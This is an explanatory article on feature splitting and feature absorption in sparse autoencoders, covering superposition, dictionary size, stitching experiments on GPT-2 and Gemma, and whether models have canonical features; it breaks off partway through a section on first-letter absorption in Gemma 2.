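# Feature splitting in sparse autoencoders, and whether a model has one true set of features

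## What is a feature, and how does a sparse autoencoder look for one?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one to break that activity into parts a person can examine one at a time. It is one of the main tools of mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how a network computes its outputs. Most people in the field call the parts "features", and an SAE's "dictionary" is the full list of features it has learned.

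The entries on the list depend on how long the researcher allows it to be. A part that looks like one thing in a short list often splits into several narrower things in a longer one. This is called feature splitting. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives an early example, in which one entry for base64 text (binary data written as letters and digits) became three. Splitting makes it unclear whether the entries are parts of the model or products of the method.

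### Activations and neurons

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token position has a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers, called the activation. In nearly all current language models, each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, so the activation at a given depth is the token's starting vector plus everything the earlier layers have added.

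A single neuron, one number in the list, would be easy to interpret if it responded to only one thing. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes an ideal image classifier in which one neuron would fire only for the colour red and another only for a left-facing curve. Real neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Bricken and colleagues studied a very small language model, with one layer and 512 neurons, and found a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such a neuron is called polysemantic, and an observer can infer very little from knowing that it fired.

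### More features than dimensions

The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A 512-dimensional space has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but for a great many more that are nearly at right angles. If each feature takes one of these directions, the features overlap a little, so reading one picks up some interference from the rest. This interference does little harm as long as few features are present at once.

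Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest case of superposition, in which two features share a single number. Each feature is either on (1) or off (0), and the number stored is h = f₁ − f₂, so h is 1 when only f₁ is on and −1 when only f₂ is on. A ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, recovers both features: f₁ is ReLU(h) and f₂ is ReLU(−h). This fails only when both features are on, because they cancel and h is zero, just as it is when both are off. If each feature is on independently with probability p, this happens with probability p². At p = 0.01, that is one input in ten thousand, and the readout explains about 99% of the variance of each feature. A linear readout never explains more than half, however rare the features are. Recovering both features accurately therefore requires sparse features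 and a nonlinear readout.

Superposition would produce polysemantic neurons, but other things can produce them too. Shi and colleagues point out that two features stored at right angles, with no overlap, will both show up in both neurons if one rotates the pair by 45 degrees. Bricken and colleagues found another cause when they trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This rules out superposition, yet the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain this with an example in which one on-off neuron helps predict which of four equally likely tokens comes next. If it fires only for token A, three tokens remain possible the rest of the time, and the average loss is about 0.8. If it fires for both A and B, two tokens always remain possible, and the loss is about 0.7, so the polysemantic neuron gives better predictions. In their long survey of the field, *Understanding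 AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) accordingly still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

### Features as directions

That a feature is a direction at all is a separate assumption, the linear representation hypothesis. It goes back to word vectors in which "king" minus "queen" came out close to "man" minus "woman", as if one fixed arrow stood for gender. Applied to a whole activation x, it reads

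x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, which has length 1 and stays the same for every input. The number fᵢ(x) is the strength of that feature on this input, and b is a constant offset.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version of the hypothesis, that every feature a network uses is a direction, from a weak version, that some are. The strong version has known counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. The weak version is hard to refute because a few examples are enough to satisfy it. An SAE does not settle the matter, because it can only write an activation as a sum of directions.

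### How the autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder has to find the directions and their strengths together, from a large set of activations alone. When there are more directions than dimensions, the same activation can be written as a weighted sum of directions in infinitely many ways. The task becomes manageable if we also require sparsity, meaning that each activation should need only a few of the directions.

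An SAE does this in two steps. The encoder takes the activation x and computes a strength for every entry in the dictionary:

f = σ(Ex + e)

E is a matrix of learned weights, e is a vector of learned offsets, and σ is a function that sets most of the results to zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from those strengths:

x̂ = Df + b

Each column of the matrix D is one direction in the dictionary. A column of D together with the matching row of E makes up one latent: the row governs when it fires, and the column, its decoder direction, is what it adds to the reconstruction when it does. Training adjusts all these numbers to make a loss as small as possible:

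loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second grows as the strengths f become less sparse, and λ sets how much weight it gets. Training uses no labels. Researchers look at the text on which a latent fires most strongly and try to say what it responds to only after training.

The encoder is deliberately crude. Older sparse coding methods run a separate search for the best feature strengths for each activation, which is too slow for the 8 billion activations that Bricken and colleagues used. They also chose a crude encoder because a more powerful search might recover features that the model itself cannot access.

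There are four common ways to enforce sparsity:

- **ReLU with L1** sets negative strengths to zero and penalises the sum of the rest, which also makes the surviving strengths too small.
- **TopK** keeps the k largest strengths for each activation and sets all the others to zero.
- **BatchTopK** applies the same budget across a whole batch during training, so that some activations get more than k latents and others fewer.
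- **JumpReLU** learns a separate threshold for each latent, sets any strength below it to zero, and penalises the number of active latents directly.

A toy example shows the arithmetic. Suppose activations have only two numbers, the offset b is zero, and the dictionary has three latents with invented meanings: *French*, with direction (1, 0); *formal*, with direction (0, 1); and *legal*, with direction (0.6, 0.8). At some word in a French contract the activation is (2.7, 0.8). The encoder gives French a strength of 2, legal a strength of 1 and formal a strength of 0, and the decoder adds up:

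2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8)

The result misses by 0.1 in one coordinate, a squared error of 0.01. With an L1 penalty and λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × (2 + 1) = 0.3, and the loss is 0.31. French at 2.6 and formal at 0.8 also add up to (2.6, 0.8), so the error is the same, but the penalty is 0.34 and the loss is 0.35. L1 therefore gives "French and legal" a lower loss than "very French and formal". If the rule were instead a limit of two latents per activation, the two descriptions would have the same loss, and only other activations in the training data could make one better than the other.

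### What the analyst chooses

Before training a sparse autoencoder, researchers choose the dictionary size (also called the width), the degree of sparsity, the sparsity rule, the layer, the text that supplies the activations, and the seed, a number that sets the random starting weights. They usually report sparsity as L0, the average number of latents active on one input.

SAEs vary widely in size. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on the same 512 neurons. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, with 768 to 98,304 latents and an L0 between 35 and 44. Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, the download page for a collection of ready-made SAEs, lists SAEs at three sites in every layer of models with 270 million to 27 billion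 parameters. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) uses SAEs from the same collection with about 16,000 and 262,000 latents, each at several levels of sparsity.

Choosing a layer means choosing which part of the model to study, while width, sparsity rule and seed are settings of the SAE itself. Researchers have no reason to prefer one seed to another, yet Barez and colleagues report that SAEs that differ only in seed can learn substantially different dictionaries.

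### Three meanings of "feature"

Some of the confusion arises because papers use "feature" to mean different things. Lee and colleagues use it for a property of the input, meaning any concept or relation in it that researchers try to measure or manipulate inside the network. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) uses it similarly, for a pattern in the input that a particular layer encodes. Barez and colleagues define a feature more strictly, as a structure among the activations that predicts a concept and also has a causal effect on it, which makes it something like a variable the model uses. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) uses the word for a unit in the SAE, so calling something a feature in this sense doesn't yet imply anything about the model.

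*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) finds that researchers use "feature" for neurons, directions, dictionary entries and nodes in circuits, and attributes this to real disagreement about the right level of analysis. It also contrasts interpretability with the neighbouring field of causal representation learning, where researchers assume that true hidden factors generated the data and then ask whether a method can recover them. Interpretability researchers mostly don't make that assumption.

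The properties a person would use to describe an input can differ from the variables a model represents. Lee and colleagues recount a 2023 experiment by Nanda and colleagues on a GPT model trained on records of Othello games. The experimenters fitted linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict one property from the activations. Probes for whether a stone was black or white were only 62 to 75% accurate, while probes for "my stone" against "your stone" were 99% accurate. The model represents ownership along a direction, even though a human onlooker would naturally describe the same board by colour.

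An SAE's latents may not match what the model represents. Shi and colleagues note that a feature that is easy to describe in words need not be one the network uses. It therefore helps to distinguish "latent" from "feature". Leask and colleagues define a latent as something the SAE has learned, as opposed to a feature of the data. If we use "latent" for the dictionary entry and "feature" for what the model itself represents, whether latents match features remains an open empirical question.

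### Comparing two dictionaries

To tell whether two SAEs have learned the same latent, researchers often compare decoder directions by cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two directions are identical and 0 when they are perpendicular. Leask and colleagues used it to compare their GPT-2 dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 latents, matching each latent in one dictionary to the most similar latent in the other. One pair scored 0.99, and both latents fired strongly on the same text. A latent for the phrase "make sure" in the larger dictionary scored no higher than about 0.3 with any latent in the smaller one.

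Many cases fall in between, so a match needs a threshold, and ruling out chance is not enough to set one. In the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 Small, the similarity of two random directions is typically within about 0.04 of zero, so even the 0.3 for "make sure" is far beyond coincidence, though nobody would call the two latents the same. Leask and colleagues set the threshold at 0.7 for GPT-2 and at 0.4 for SAEs trained on Google's Gemma 2, in both cases after exploratory analysis. They could check the GPT-2 threshold by adding latents to the smaller SAE. Latents scoring below 0.7 tended to improve its reconstruction, while those above 0.7 tended to duplicate what was already there. Bricken and colleagues compared the inputs on which latents fire instead of their directions, and linked latents with a similarity above about 0.4, partly to keep their diagram small enough to read. In the toy dictionary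 above, French and legal have a similarity of 0.6, so they would match at the Gemma 2 threshold but not at the GPT-2 one. Any count of the latents two dictionaries share therefore depends on the threshold chosen.

### Canonical units

An ideal dictionary would contain what Leask and colleagues call a canonical set of units, which meets three conditions. It is *unique*, so there are no alternative versions of it. It is *complete*, so it includes everything the model represents. And it is *atomic*, so no unit divides into smaller ones. A latent for French legal text would not be atomic if it were only the sum of the French and legal latents.

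Researchers have disagreed from the start about whether a model has one set of features that a good enough method would find, or has features only relative to the dictionary size, objective, architecture and data that an analyst chose. Bricken and colleagues asked in 2023 whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features, or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description". They didn't choose between the two, but they found similar latents in two separately trained models and took this as a sign that features have some existence beyond a single model. Three years later, Barez and colleagues advise researchers to present an SAE's output as one valid approximate decomposition, not as the true features. That advice is compatible both with there being true features that SAEs miss and with there being none.

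## What happens to the features when the dictionary grows?

Researchers have trained dictionaries of very different sizes on the same activations. The longer dictionaries contain latents for things that the shorter ones missed, but they also break up latents that had looked good, and some of their latents resemble several old ones at once. If a model had one fixed set of features, longer dictionaries ought to add only the missing features until, past a certain length, the extra latents had nothing left to represent.

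### The first splits

Bricken and colleagues came across splitting in 2023 when they compared dictionaries of different sizes for the 512 neurons of their one-layer model. In the 512-latent dictionary, one latent seems to fire on every token of a base64 string. In the 4,096-latent dictionary, it splits into three latents that together cover the same tokens, and the 16,384-latent dictionary has many more base64 latents.

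They then tried to work out how the three latents differ. One fires mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. Those two favour nearly the same next tokens, except that the digit latent gives much less weight to further digits. This is probably because the tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, would have turned "89" into one token, so a lone "8" is unlikely to be followed by another digit. The researchers saw no clear pattern in the third latent until they noticed that it fired strongly on "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces. The strings on which it fired most strongly contained stretches of ordinary text when decoded, while the strongest examples for the letter and digit latents contained none. The researchers had not been looking for a difference between base64 that encodes text and base64 that doesn't.

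Latents for technical writing split in a similar way. The 512-latent dictionary has a latent for the word "the" in mathematical prose, which makes general mathematical nouns such as "denominator", "remainder" and "theorem" more likely to come next when it fires. The 16,384-latent dictionary has versions for narrower fields, which make different nouns more likely: "dataset" and "classifier" for machine learning, "quotient" and "subgroup" for abstract algebra, and "gauge", "Lagrangian" and "spacetime" for gravitation and field theory. Larger dictionaries also separate "the" from "a", since slightly different nouns follow each. One has over a hundred latents that respond mainly to "the", in different contexts.

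The differences in prediction matter because the SAE is trained only on activations, not on the model's predictions. If the split latents push the predictions in different and sensible directions, the distinction between machine learning prose and algebra prose must exist somewhere in the model and not just in the SAE. This doesn't show that the model has a separate unit for "the" in each field. It could have one feature for "the" and others for the fields, and the effects might look much the same.

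Splitting also helped Bricken and colleagues explain some latents that had looked like bugs. Small dictionaries contain many latents that fire on every instance of a single token, such as a "P" at the start of a word. This is odd because the model can learn what tends to follow "P" without using these neurons. They argue that the model has many features for "P" in different contexts, which a small dictionary lumps together. Larger dictionaries do contain many narrower "P" latents. Some latents in the large dictionaries are so specific that they fire one after another through a single stock phrase from software licences, "FITNESS FOR A PARTICULAR PURPOSE".

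From this they conjectured that there is an idealised set of features that an SAE with an unlimited dictionary would return, and that these features come in tight clusters. For instance, several features might fire on full stops in different contexts, but all of them should predict a space and a capital letter, so the model would give them similar directions. A small dictionary covers each cluster with one broad latent, while a large one has enough latents to represent the members separately. If this is right, choosing the correct dictionary size matters less than it might seem, because a small dictionary summarises a larger one.

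Bricken and colleagues linked latents that fire on similar text and found that latents at one dictionary size both split and merge to form the latents at the next. The latents therefore don't form a simple family tree, in which each narrow latent descends from exactly one broad latent. A broad latent isn't always a plain summary of narrower ones, but this doesn't refute the conjecture, since a small dictionary might divide up the clusters badly.

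### Larger dictionaries for a larger model

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, repeated the one-layer experiment on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. They trained three dictionaries, with 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 latents (1M, 4M and 34M). On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations. The share of dead latents, those that never fired over a sample of 10 million tokens, was about 2% in the 1M dictionary, 35% in the 4M and 65% in the 34M. The largest dictionary therefore had only about 12 million working latents, roughly twelve times as many as the smallest.

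*Scaling Monosemanticity* gives San Francisco as its example of splitting. The 1M dictionary has one latent for the city, the 4M dictionary has two, and the 34M dictionary has eleven. The 34M dictionary also has a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the latents with the most similar directions stand for other places in the city, such as Alcatraz and the Presidio. Latents for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite are somewhat further away, and those for tourist attractions in other countries are further still. In the 1M dictionary, the bridge, the Eiffel Tower and the Sistine Chapel all activate the same broad latent for popular tourist attractions.

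Some latents in the larger dictionaries did not come from splitting. The 4M and 34M dictionaries both have a group of earthquake latents in the same neighbourhood, but the 1M dictionary has none there, and even its nearest latents seem unrelated to earthquakes.

The researchers also checked how much of a subject each dictionary covers. They gave Sonnet a phrase naming something and took the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token. Claude wrote a description of each latent, and a person judged whether any description specifically identified the thing named. Sonnet can list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but only about 60% of the boroughs had their own latent in the 34M dictionary.

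A dictionary can represent something without having a dedicated latent for it. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together specify New York City. The borough test shows that the dictionary has no dedicated latent for many things the model has information about, but it can't show whether the model represents each of them as a single feature.

Whether something gets its own latent depends heavily on how often it comes up. Chemical elements that appear often in the training text almost always have one, and rarely mentioned elements don't. Templeton and colleagues measured this for elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 examples of each. In every dictionary, a concept has an even chance of getting its own latent at a frequency of roughly

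1 / (number of working latents)

or slightly below that. For the 1M dictionary this is about one mention per million tokens, and for the 34M dictionary about one per 12 million. When the researchers rescaled the frequencies by the number of working latents, the curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincided. By this rule, a concept that turns up once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion working latents.

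The computation needed to train a sparse autoencoder grows with the number of latents multiplied by the amount of training data. *Scaling Monosemanticity* suggests that the data needed may also grow in proportion to the number of latents. If so, the computation grows with the square of the number of latents, and going from 12 million working latents to a billion would take about 7,000 times as much.

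The frequency rule makes it harder to treat a dictionary as an inventory of the model, because whether an element gets a latent depends partly on the text the analyst used. Templeton and colleagues couldn't separate this effect from that of the model's own training, since the text they used for the SAEs was very similar to Sonnet's training data.

### Telling new latents from split ones

San Francisco and the earthquakes are hand-picked examples. Finding out how much of a larger dictionary is new, and how much is old material divided more finely, requires sorting all of its latents. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* (Bussmann, Leask and colleagues, 2024) proposed inserting latents from the larger dictionary into a smaller one and measuring how the reconstruction error changes. Leask and colleagues developed the method further in 2025. Latents can be moved this way because both dictionaries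 reconstruct the same activations, so a decoder direction from one works unchanged in the other.

If the transplanted latent carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked, the reconstruction error falls. If it duplicates information already there, the SAE adds that information twice. Suppose an activation contains the direction for French at strength 2, and the smaller dictionary already has a French latent that supplies exactly that. A second French latent adds another 2, so the reconstruction has strength 4 and the squared error rises from 0 to 4. Using the new latent therefore requires removing the old one.

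Nobody can test every combination of latents, so stitching uses cosine similarity as a shortcut:

1. For each latent in the larger dictionary, compute its cosine similarity with every latent in the smaller one and keep the highest value.
2. If that value is below a threshold, label the latent *novel*. Otherwise label it a *reconstruction* latent.
3. Add the novel latents to the smaller dictionary one by one.
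4. Link every pair of latents, one from each dictionary, whose similarity is above the threshold. The links form connected groups. In each group, remove the smaller dictionary's latents and put in the larger dictionary's.
5. Track the error and L0 throughout.

Leask and colleagues applied this to their eight GPT-2 dictionaries, with a threshold of 0.7, and to two dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B with 16,384 and 32,768 latents, with a threshold of 0.4. The clearest figures are for the step from 768 to 1,536 latents in GPT-2. Of the 1,536 latents, 657 were novel and 879 were reconstruction latents. Bussmann and colleagues added each of them to the smaller dictionary separately, without removing anything, and counted how often the error fell:

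| Latents added | Error fell | Error rose |
|---|---|---|
| 657 novel | 628 | 29 |
| 879 reconstruction | 281 | 598 |

The novel label is mostly accurate, since about 96% of those latents improved the smaller dictionary. The reconstruction label is less reliable. Nearly a third of the latents that supposedly repeat old information also reduced the error, so many of them probably overlap with an old latent and add something new. Bussmann and colleagues acknowledge choosing the 0.7 cutoff somewhat arbitrarily, though it is close to 0.707, the cosine of 45 degrees, which is halfway between pointing the same way as the old latent and being perpendicular to it.

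The "make sure" latent is novel, meaning it had no close match in the 768-latent dictionary. That dictionary's error is 0.59 higher on text where the latent fires than on other text, while the larger dictionary's error is only 0.29 higher. Leask and colleagues found the same pattern on average across all 657 novel latents, which is good evidence that the smaller dictionary was missing what these latents represent rather than representing it differently.

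Adding all 657 novel latents reduced the smaller dictionary's error by almost 10%, from 2.72 to about 2.45. An ordinary dictionary of 1,536 latents has an error of 2.22, so the novel latents account for roughly half the gain from doubling the dictionary. This comparison is rough because adding latents also raises L0.

Swapping, by contrast, lowers L0 on average, because the larger dictionary uses fewer active latents to express similar information. Its effect on the error is less clear. Bussmann and colleagues report that most individual swaps increased the error, while Leask and colleagues found that swapping reduced it on average as they moved from 768 latents to 12,288 in four steps. Both can be true if a few swaps reduce it a lot. Either way, novel latents mainly make the reconstruction more accurate, while splitting mainly makes it sparser. Such splits may result as much from training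 the SAE to give sparse descriptions as from anything in the model.

### Latents with several parents

The simplest groups that stitching finds contain one latent from each dictionary, and the two are nearly the same. In the GPT-2 pair that scored 0.99, for example, both latents fire on the word "with". When a latent simply splits, the old latent has links to two or more new ones. But Leask and colleagues also found new latents with links to several old ones. They interpret these as interpolations or compositions of the old latents, much like the merging that Bricken and colleagues saw in 2023. They built a second method, the meta-SAE, to break such latents into parts.

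The threshold affects how many latents of this kind turn up. When old directions are perpendicular to one another, the squares of a new latent's similarities to them can't add up to more than 1. Two matches at 0.7 already add up to 0.98, so a new latent can match two perpendicular old ones only if it lies almost exactly halfway between them, and it can't match three. At the 0.4 threshold for Gemma, it could match up to six. Both limits are looser when the old latents overlap. At 0.7, then, a new latent can be a mixture of several old ones, or mostly one with a little of another, and still not count as having several parents.

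Even an ordinary split can be interpreted in two ways. A commenter on the 2024 stitching post asked whether narrow latents are separate alternatives, only one of which is normally present, or corners of a shared space that the model mixes freely, like red, green and blue. In the first case, the broad latent is a category and the narrow latents are its members. In the second, the number of narrow latents needn't correspond to anything in the model, because a different set of corners can describe the same space. The commenter suggested the days of the week as a test. In GPT-2, a single weekday latent in the 768-latent dictionary splits into latents for individual days in the 49,152-latent one, and there are also latents that fire on several days. The weekday direction lies close to the average of the directions for the individual days. This is consistent with both a category of seven members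 and seven points around a circle, with the weekday latent pointing to the centre.

### Does the growth come to an end?

The eight GPT-2 dictionaries cover a 128-fold range of sizes, so they give some idea of whether larger dictionaries eventually stop helping. The last column shows how much of the model's ability to predict text remains when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activation. Replacing the activation with zeros scores 0%, and leaving it unchanged scores 100%.

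| Dictionary size | L0 | Reconstruction error | Prediction recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | 91.5% |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 | 94.2% |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 | 95.5% |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 | 96.5% |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 | 97.1% |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.33 | 97.5% |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 | 97.8% |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 98.0% |

From 3,072 latents upwards, L0 hardly changes, so the later reductions in error don't come from using more latents at a time. The reductions do get smaller, from 18% at the first doubling to about 6% at the last. But the error is still falling at 98,304 latents, which is 128 for every dimension of the activation, so these results don't show a size at which the dictionary is complete.

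There may be no single right size even for one layer of one model. Another commenter on the stitching post pointed out that any dictionary splits some features too finely and hasn't yet found others because they are too rare. Bussmann and colleagues tried to get around this by combining novel latents from dictionaries of several sizes and retraining the decoder. They called the results "Frankenstein" SAEs. One with 40,214 latents had a lower error than the ordinary dictionary of 98,304. But Frankenstein SAEs use far more latents at a time. One with 10,485 latents had an L0 of about 110, against 44 for an ordinary dictionary of similar size, and relaxing the sparsity penalty would also have reduced the error. The experiment is suggestive, but it doesn't show that mixing sizes gives a better description at the same sparsity.

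*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes a cleaner test, using small networks whose features are known in advance. Each network had 64 hidden neurons and learned three parity tasks (deciding whether the number of 1s among four bits is odd or even), which limited how many meaningful features it could have. The dictionaries ranged from half as many latents as neurons to 16 times as many. With a very weak sparsity penalty (0.01), the feature count kept growing with the dictionary. With penalties of 0.1 and above, it levelled off, although a penalty of 10 suppressed the features entirely.

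The paper compares the problem to measuring a coastline, which gets longer as the ruler gets shorter, and takes the levelling off as a sign that the count reflects the network's own structure. That seems reasonable for a network this simple. The levelling off also shows that endless splitting isn't inevitable. But whether the count levels off depends on the penalty, and the paper acknowledges that the absolute number still varies with the design of the SAE. For a language model, there is no known list of features to check the count against.

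### Splitting in recent collections

Most researchers now use ready-made dictionaries, and the groups that release them treat splitting in different ways. *Llama Scope* (2024) offers dictionaries of about 32,000 and 128,000 latents for every layer of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. It presents splitting as an advantage that "enables the discovery of new features". This description doesn't distinguish between old latents that have divided more finely and latents that are new, as stitching does.

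*Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) provides dictionaries for seven of Alibaba's Qwen models. Two of these are mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only part of the network. For these two, the team released dictionaries of 128,000 latents as well as the usual ones of 32,000, to capture more fine-grained structure. But the wider dictionaries allow 100 active latents per token and the narrower ones 50, so comparing them mixes the effects of size and sparsity.

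Google's releases are better suited to studying splitting. For Gemma 2, they included six dictionaries, each twice the size of the one before, from about 16,000 latents to 524,000. With each doubling, most latents fire less often, as one would expect if larger dictionaries add narrower and rarer concepts. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes dictionaries of about 16,000, 64,000, 256,000 and a million latents, trained at selected layers of the newer Gemma 3 models with the same sparsity targets at each width. It reports that wider dictionaries reconstruct activations better and that their latents are about as easy to interpret, so ease of interpretation gives no strong reason to prefer one size. Google recommends 64,000 or 256,000 latents for general use, but this is practical advice, not an estimate of how many features the models have.

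Unlike the earlier dictionaries, these were trained with a Matryoshka loss, named after the Russian nesting dolls. Google required the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation by itself, then a longer part that includes the first, and so on up to the full length. *Beyond a Bag of Features* explains that the early latents tend to be broad and widely reused, while the later ones represent more specific concepts. A broad San Francisco latent could then stay in the dictionary alongside narrower ones for its landmarks, instead of being replaced by them. McDougall and colleagues list feature splitting among the open questions for users of their dictionaries, and ask whether Matryoshka training helps to resolve it.

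## Why does training for sparsity split and merge features?

An SAE's loss measures reconstruction error and sparsity, not whether the latents match the model's features. In small examples where the features are known, simple arithmetic shows that the dictionary with the lowest loss often doesn't match them.

### Colours and shapes

Suppose a model represents coloured shapes with six features: red, green, blue, circle, square and triangle. Their directions have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. Every input has one colour and one shape, both at strength 1, so the activation for a blue square is blue + square. Leask and colleagues use this example to explain why some latents in a larger dictionary resemble several latents in a smaller one.

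A dictionary with one latent per feature has six latents, and two of them fire on each input. A dictionary with one latent per combination has nine, and only one fires. Both reconstruct every activation perfectly, but they differ in their L1 penalty. The separate latents for blue and square fire at strength 1 each, which adds up to 2. The direction of a "blue square" latent must have length 1, so it is (blue + square)/√2, and the latent has to fire at strength √2 to produce the whole activation:

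√2 × (blue + square)/√2 = blue + square

The total strength falls from 2 to about 1.41, with no loss of accuracy. A penalty on the number of active latents, as in JumpReLU, falls by half. TopK has no sparsity penalty, but using one latent for the blue square leaves another free to reconstruct something else in the activation.

This can happen even if blue and square occur together no more often than chance and the model doesn't represent blue squares in any special way. The model has six features, and the nine-latent dictionary contains none of them. The blue square latent lies exactly halfway between blue and square, so stitching at the GPT-2 threshold would link it to both.

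The number of combinations grows quickly. With three attributes of ten values each, there are three ways to divide up the work:

| Dictionary | Latents needed | Active per input | Total strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| One latent per value | 30 | 3 | 3 |
| Two attributes combined, the third separate | 110 | 2 | 2.41 |
| All three combined | 1,000 | 1 | 1.73 |

In general, representing m attributes with v values each takes either mv latents, one per value, at a total strength of m, or v^m latents, one per combination, at a total strength of √m. The loss does not penalize the extra latents, which methods based on description length try to correct. The main limit on combination latents is the dictionary's fixed size, since each one takes a place that could have gone to a feature the dictionary lacks.

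Suppose λ = 0.1. A latent for a missing feature of strength 1 removes a squared error of 1 and adds a penalty of 0.1, so it lowers the loss by 0.9 each time the feature occurs. If the dictionary already has latents for blue and square, adding one for blue square lowers the loss by only 0.1 × 0.59, or about 0.06, each time the combination occurs. The combined latent is therefore the better addition only if the combination occurs at least about 15 times as often as the missing feature. In language, some combinations of common features are far more than 15 times as frequent as rare features, so a growing dictionary should gain both kinds of latent, as happened in the stitching experiments.

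Features must also appear in fairly steady proportions for combining them to lower the loss, because a composite latent fixes the ratio between its parts. If blue has strength 1 and square has strength 0.5, the blue square latent's closest reconstruction is 0.75 of each. The squared error is then 0.125, which at λ = 0.1 is more than the saving in the penalty.

### Nested concepts

Colour and shape vary independently, but many concepts are nested. For instance, every comma is a punctuation mark. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to distinguish splitting from absorption. If the activation for a comma is the sum of a punctuation direction and a comma direction, a single latent for the sum again has a sparsity penalty of 1.41 instead of 2. Once every kind of punctuation mark has such a latent, the general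 punctuation latent is redundant and disappears from the dictionary, which is ordinary feature splitting. The punctuation direction remains only as a shared part of the narrower latents' directions.

If only some kinds of punctuation mark have their own latents, the general punctuation latent stays in the dictionary but stops firing on those kinds, which is called feature absorption. Bussmann and colleagues found a clear case in a small model trained on children's stories. In a dictionary of 300 latents, one latent fires on female words, including "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In a dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding latent no longer fires on "Lily" or "Sue", which now have their own latents.

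Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, worked out why this lowers the loss. Take a parent feature p and a child feature c that never occurs without it, such as "starts with S" and the word "short". The directions are perpendicular and of length 1, and each activation is either p alone or p + c. Two latents can describe these activations in two ways:

| Solution | Latent | Encoder | Decoder |
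|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | Parent | p | p |
| Faithful | Child | c | c |
| Absorbing | Parent | p − c | p |
| Absorbing | Child | c | p + c |

In the absorbing solution, when only the parent is present:

- the parent latent fires at (p − c) · p = 1
- the child latent gives c · p = 0
- the reconstruction is p

When both are present:

- the parent latent gives (p − c) · (p + c) = 1 − 1 = 0
- the child latent fires at c · (p + c) = 1
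- the reconstruction is p + c

Both reconstructions are perfect and use only one latent each, whereas the faithful solution needs two whenever the child feature is present. In the sparser solution, however, the parent latent means "starts with S, but isn't 'short'".

The absorbing child latent's decoder direction has length 1.41. If training holds every direction at length 1, the latent must fire at 1.41, so the sparsity penalty still falls, but from 2 to 1.41 rather than to 1. The penalty also falls steadily between the faithful solution and absorption. Chanin and colleagues let the parent's encoder be p − δc and the child's decoder be c + δp, with δ going from 0 (faithful) to 1 (absorbing). The reconstruction is perfect at every value of δ, while the penalty when both features are present is 2 − δ. An SAE that begins at the faithful solution can therefore drift into absorption without its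 loss rising.

Absorption also requires no extra latents, unlike the nine combinations of colour and shape, so limiting the dictionary to one latent per feature doesn't prevent it. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this by training an SAE with four latents on artificial activations made from four perpendicular features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature could occur only alongside another, those two showed the absorbing pattern, and the SAE still recovered the other two. Shi and colleagues point out that superposition plays no part in this, since the directions don't overlap, so a hierarchy and a sparsity penalty are enough to cause absorption.

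Real features are less regular, and the results are less clean. When the parent's strength varied, its latent fired at 0.22 on an input with both features at full strength, and not at all when the parent's strength dropped to 0.75. When the child occurred without its parent 5% of the time, the parent latent fired at 0.67 when the child was present and at 1 when it was absent. Chanin and colleagues call this partial absorption. They also found full absorption with BatchTopK, which has no L1 penalty. *C²R* (2026) proposes a training penalty against features leaking into other latents, and uses a single number for the extent of the leak to cover splitting and both degrees of absorption.

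### Absorption in language models

To look for absorption in a real model, researchers need a property they can check on every input, so Chanin and colleagues chose the first letter of a word. They gave Gemma 2 2B a few examples of words with their first letters, followed by a new word, and recorded the activation at that word. For each letter, they trained a linear probe on 80% of the words and tested it on the rest. They then searched Google's public dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents for the latent whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's.

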